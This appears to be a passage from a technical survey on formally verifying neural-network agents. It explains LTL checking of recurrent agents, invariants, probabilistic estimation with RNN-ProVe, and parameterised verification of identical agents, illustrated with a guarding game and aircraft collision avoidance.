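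A decidable problem can still be impractical to solve. The four continuous variables of VCAS[2], stored in double precision, have up to 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) combinations of values. VCAS[2] avoids undecidability more simply, because τ reaches zero within 40 steps and ends the encounter. The decidability result matters more for systems that keep running, such as a robot swarm.

### Claims about entire runs

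Hosseini and colleagues verify several agents with memory against formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula describes a single run, and a system satisfies it if every run from every initial state does. The main operators are X ("at the next step"), F ("at some point"), G ("always") and U ("until"). For example:

- **G safe** means that the system is safe at every step.
- **F G safe** means that from some point onwards the system stays safe.
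- **G(alert → F clear)** means that every alert eventually clears.

The agents' memory usually takes the form of a recurrent network, which passes numbers from one step to the next. If mₜ is the memory after step t and xₜ is the new input, a simple version computes

mₜ = max(0, W mₜ₋₁ + V xₜ + b)

where training fixes the matrices W and V and the vector b. In VCAS[2], the only thing a network's output carries over to the next step is which of nine advisories came last. A recurrent network can carry many real numbers, and the verifier has to work out which values they can take.

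*Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) handled this by unrolling the recurrent network into a long feed-forward one that covers a fixed number of steps. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) points out that the computation required for unrolling grows exponentially with the number of steps.

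### Bounds that loosen with time

Hosseini and colleagues start with bound propagation through time. The tool computes a range for every quantity after the first step, uses those ranges to compute the ones after the second, and so on. This is fast, but the ranges become looser at every step. In their example, a small recurrent network has an output z that should never exceed 2. Simple bounds prove this at step 2 but not at step 3, where an exact method is needed.

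An even simpler network, invented here for illustration, behaves in the same way. It has two memory units, p and q, which both start at zero. At each step it receives an input u between 0 and 1 and computes

pₜ = max(0, pₜ₋₁ + uₜ)

qₜ = max(0, qₜ₋₁ + uₜ)

zₜ = pₜ − qₜ

The two units always hold the same number, so z is always zero. Interval arithmetic treats them as independent:

| Step | Range of p | Range of q | Upper bound on z | True value of z |
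|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 3 | 0 |

At step 3 the bound no longer proves that z ≤ 2, although no input can make p equal to 3 while q is 0.

The exact method is a mixed-integer program, with the same constraints for each ReLU as in VENMAS. It is recursive, so the program for step 3 adds the constraints for one more step to the program for step 2. In the example, both units are always on, so p₃ = q₃ = u₁ + u₂ + u₃. Adding the condition z₃ ≥ 2 makes the program infeasible, so z₃ is always below 2.

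Adaptive splitting tightens bounds by dividing a set of inputs or states into parts. For example, let y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with x between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds each term by 1, which gives y ≤ 2. If we split the range at x = 0, one of the two terms is zero in each half, and the bound becomes y ≤ 1, which is exact. Adaptive splitting divides only the parts where the bounds are still inconclusive, which avoids computing bounds on a fine grid everywhere.

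### Loops and invariants

These methods all cover a fixed number of steps. To handle formulas without a step limit, Hosseini and colleagues search for two kinds of finite evidence about infinite runs.

A lasso is a run that returns to an earlier state and can then repeat the loop forever. It can disprove a claim that something eventually happens. In the small network above, if the input is always zero, p and q stay at zero. This one-step loop disproves the claim that p eventually reaches 1. The search needs only one extra constraint, that the state at some step equals the state at an earlier one. The agents' memories are part of the state, so they must return to their earlier values too.

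When states contain real numbers, a run can violate a property without ever repeating a state. If x starts at 1 and halves at every step, it never reaches zero and never takes the same value twice. A search for lassos would therefore go on forever without disproving the claim that x eventually reaches zero.

An inductive invariant can prove that something bad never happens. It is a set of states J that meets three conditions:

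1. Every initial state is in J.
2. Every state that can follow a state in J is also in J.
3. Every state in J is safe.

Each condition involves at most one step, so a tool can check it with a mixed-integer program if linear constraints define J. Together, the conditions guarantee the property at every step. For the small network, J can be the set of states where p and q are equal and not negative. The initial state is in J, adding the same input to both units keeps them equal, and z is zero when they are equal. This proves that z ≤ 2 at every step, even though the interval bounds keep getting looser.

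The hard part is finding J. The set of all safe states usually does not work. Two aircraft 101 ft apart vertically are safe in altitude, but if they are closing at 40 ft/s, they will be 61 ft apart a second later, so J would also have to limit their climb rates. The unbounded-time proofs for VerticalCAS used an invariant of this kind, but people had already supplied it as an envelope of acceptable advisories.

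A tool can search for violations of a claim such as G safe after one step, then two, then three. If the system is unsafe, this search eventually finds a violation. But some safe systems have no invariant that finitely many linear constraints can describe. If every safe system had one, a tool could alternate between longer searches for violations and longer lists of candidate invariants, and one of the two would always succeed. The tool would then decide the problem, which the Turing machine proof shows is impossible.

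### Tenfold faster, on small test problems

Hosseini and colleagues tested their algorithms on single-agent and multi-agent problems from Gymnasium and PettingZoo, two public collections of test environments for reinforcement learning. The algorithms verified formulas with no step limit, and on formulas with a limit they were about ten times faster than earlier tools. The slowest was the 2019 tool, which unrolls the network. The comparison also included the tool from *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023). That paper had already introduced a sound algorithm for verifying single agents without a step limit.

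A tenfold speed-up adds few steps if the running time still grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each extra step triples the time, as in one check of VCAS[2], a tool ten times faster would manage about two more steps in the same time. An invariant avoids this growth, so finding one matters more than the speed-up.

Alessio Lomuscio co-authored all three tools in this line of work, and comparisons with other groups' work are difficult. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, list the lack of standard benchmarks for multi-step verification as an open problem. They also name agents with memory and multi-agent systems as two of the main gaps in current methods.

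### The same runs, different abilities

LTL can express claims about all runs and, through negation, about some run. For example, if a system does not satisfy "never safe", at least one run is safe at some point. LTL cannot express what one pilot can achieve against the other.

Two example systems, A and B, each last one step and have two pilots, one flying the ownship and one flying the intruder, who can each climb or descend. In system A, the next state is safe if the ownship climbs and unsafe if it descends, whatever the intruder does. In system B, the intruder's choice decides the outcome in the same way, whatever the ownship does.

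Both systems have the same two runs, one that ends safely and one that does not. Every LTL formula about safety therefore has the same truth value in both. But ⟪own⟫X safe is true in A and false in B, so no LTL formula can replace it, however many steps the formula covers.

An LTL tool can still help if someone proposes a strategy. We could replace the ownship's free choice with a fixed rule, such as "always take the lower of the two accelerations", and check whether every remaining run is safe. If so, the ownship's pilot can guarantee safety by following the rule. This result is more useful than a "true" from VENMAS, because the rule does not need an all-knowing pilot. A failed check rules out only that rule, and another might work. Trying every possible rule would bring back the computational difficulty of the strategic problem.

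### Estimates for agents with memory

Marzari and Marchesini give up worst-case proof for speed. Their method, RNN-ProVe, estimates how often a recurrent network would choose an undesired action in a given situation, across the hidden states it could have when it reaches that situation.

Most combinations of numbers in a network's memory never occur in practice. RNN-ProVe therefore records the memories that arise during training and uses them to train a classifier that recognises plausible ones. It then samples memories at random, discards those the classifier rejects, and counts how many of the rest lead to the undesired action. If the classifier is 99% accurate, a standard statistical bound requires about 10,400 samples to test it and about as many more for the estimate, to keep the error within 5 percentage points with 99.9% confidence.

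The experiments covered a robot that must avoid obstacles on a grid and two agents that must push a box together. The table gives the estimated share of undesired choices and the computing time. The exact method handles only one agent.

| Task | Grid | Exact method | RNN-ProVe | Error margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot | 4 × 4 | 1.44% in 223 s | 1.42% in 0.027 s | 1.0 |
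| One robot | 8 × 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 13.37% in 0.021 s | 1.05 |
| One robot | 16 × 16 | no result in 45 minutes | 0.79% in 0.022 s | 2.61 |
| Two agents | 10 × 10 | not applicable | 1.18% in 0.018 s | 1.76 |
| Two agents | 20 × 20 | not applicable | 1.73% in 0.048 s | 2.12 |

Without the classifier, sampling gave 23.87% on the smallest grid, because most of the sampled memories could not occur. The classifier is therefore necessary, but it limits the guarantee because it can only learn from memories that came up in training. In the last three rows, the error margin is larger than the estimate, so the true rate could be zero. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that rare failures need very large samples. This is a serious limitation for collision avoidance, where the failures that matter are rare.

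The two-agent results also provide little evidence about interaction, because RNN-ProVe examines each agent separately and reports the worse result. This works for the box, where each agent should push whenever it stands in front of it. It would not work for two pilots at the same altitude, where climbing is a good choice for either pilot alone but disastrous if both do it. Marzari and colleagues ask in their survey when checking agents one by one is enough to guarantee that a team is safe, and it is not enough in this encounter.

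### Any number of identical agents

A designer of a robot swarm may not know how many robots will take part. Checking each swarm size in turn would never finish, so proving a property for every size requires a cutoff, a number of agents such that checking systems up to that size is enough to establish the property for all larger ones. Kouvaros explains that cutoffs do not always exist and that the general problem is undecidable, even for agents without neural networks. But if all the agents act at the same time and meet certain conditions, a tool can always compute a cutoff.

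Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024), in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, extend this approach to agents that perceive through networks. Their model imposes these conditions:

- **One template.** All the agents have the same network, rules and starting state. Only the environment may start from a range of states.
- **Anonymous actions.** An agent's next state may depend on which actions occurred in the last step, but not on who performed them or how many agents did.
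- **Individual propositions.** A basic proposition describes the local state of one agent, such as "agent 1 is alive".
- **Bounded formulas about all runs or some run.** A formula may use AX or EX, but not both, and it may not refer to coalitions.

Because of the second condition, adding an agent that always copies an existing one does not change what any other agent observes. A large system can therefore reproduce the behavior of any smaller one. If some run of three agents keeps the first two alive, so does some run of four, because the fourth can copy the third.

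To verify a claim about m agents in a system of any size, Kouvaros and colleagues keep those m agents and replace all the others with a single "zero-one" agent. Its state is the set of local states that at least one of the replaced agents occupies, without a count of how many agents are in each. Agents in the same local state may take the same action or different ones, so at each step the zero-one agent can choose any non-empty set of permitted actions for each local state in its set.

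For a claim about all runs, the tool then needs only two checks. The first covers the m agents together with the zero-one agent. Because the zero-one agent always stands for at least one more agent, a second check covers the m agents alone. If both succeed, the claim holds for any number of agents from m upwards.

A claim that some run exists needs a different procedure, because the zero-one agent may divide into more groups than a small system has agents. The tool finds the smallest number n of real agents that can imitate the abstract system for the required number of steps. It then checks every system size from m to n. If the claim holds at n, it holds for all larger systems, even if it fails for some smaller ones.

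### The guarding game

Kouvaros and colleagues tested the method on a colony whose members must take turns to stand guard. Each agent starts with 3 health points and can have at most 4. Guarding costs 2 points and resting restores 1, but if nobody guards, everyone loses 3. An agent dies when it has no health left. A network takes the agent's health as input and determines whether it is willing to guard, though a willing agent may still choose to rest.

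They first asked whether some run keeps two given agents alive after k steps. For two steps, such a run exists in every colony of two or more agents. For three, four and five steps, one exists in every colony of three or more, but not in a colony of two.

The arithmetic explains why. In a colony of two, one agent has to guard at every step, so the pair loses at least one point in total each time. After two steps they can have 2 points each, and then neither can guard and survive. Three agents can balance the costs, as long as the network makes them willing to guard at 3 and 4 points:

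| After step | Health of agents 1, 2 and 3 | Who guards next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 3, 3 | agent 3 |
| 1 | 4, 4, 1 | agent 1 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 2 | agent 2 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 3 | agent 1 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 4 | agent 3 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 2 | agent 2 |

The state after step 5 is the same as the state after step 2, so this run is a lasso and three agents can survive forever. No formula with a step limit can express this. The two approaches would complement each other, since one extends a result to any number of steps and the other extends it to any number of agents.

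The checks used VENMAS and took the following times, in seconds. A dash means there was no reported time.

| Agents | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 1.46 | 5.49 | 61.47 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 133.28 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 1.19 | 2.31 | 4.28 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 3.41 | 17.74 | 95.83 |
| 6 | 5.09 | 17.58 | – | – |

The general result, which covers a colony of any size, requires only the rows for two and three agents. At five steps, those checks took just over three minutes in total. Checking each size separately would have stalled at six agents.

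The second question was whether the agents survive in every run. They do not, even for one step, because all of them may choose to rest. With the zero-one agent, checking this took 0.66 seconds for two named agents and one step, but 2,197 seconds for three named agents and five steps. The abstraction removes the dependence on the number of agents, but checking more steps still takes longer.

The game is also much smaller than VCAS[2]. Its network has eight ReLUs, compared with 315 for VCAS. The network's only input is a health value between 0 and 4, so a table with five entries could replace it. The experiment demonstrates the reduction, but not how the reduction would perform with a network that needs serious verification.

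### Why air traffic does not fit

Suppose we wanted to prove that any number of aircraft with VerticalCAS stay apart. We could reasonably give every aircraft the same networks and rules, but not the same starting altitude. A modeller could instead let each aircraft choose an altitude from a finite list in its first action.

Anonymous actions are a bigger obstacle because VerticalCAS needs the altitude and climb rate of a particular intruder. The modeller could divide the sky into cells and let each aircraft announce its cell through its action. Every aircraft would then know which cells were occupied, but not by how many aircraft. An aircraft therefore could not tell whether it shared its cell with another, which a collision-avoidance system has to detect.

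Smaller cells would not make it possible to prove separation, because under these conditions two agents that start in the same state and always choose the same action stay in the same state forever. This is harmless in the guarding game, but in a collision-avoidance model it means two aircraft are in the same place. The claim that every pair stays apart in every run is therefore false in any model that meets the conditions, whatever advisories the networks output.

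The method could apply to a swarm of drones that all have to avoid one aircraft outside the swarm. The environment would hold that aircraft's altitude, and each drone's percept would include its altitude relative to the aircraft, so "safe" would be a property of each drone separately. A proof could then cover a swarm of any size, but not collisions between drones.

A model of real traffic would need to let aircraft interact in pairs. Kouvaros describes such interactions for agents without neural networks, including interactions between agents with different roles. Kouvaros also describes a version of alternating-time temporal logic for any number of agents. Kouvaros and colleagues leave strategic properties of agents with neural perception to future work.
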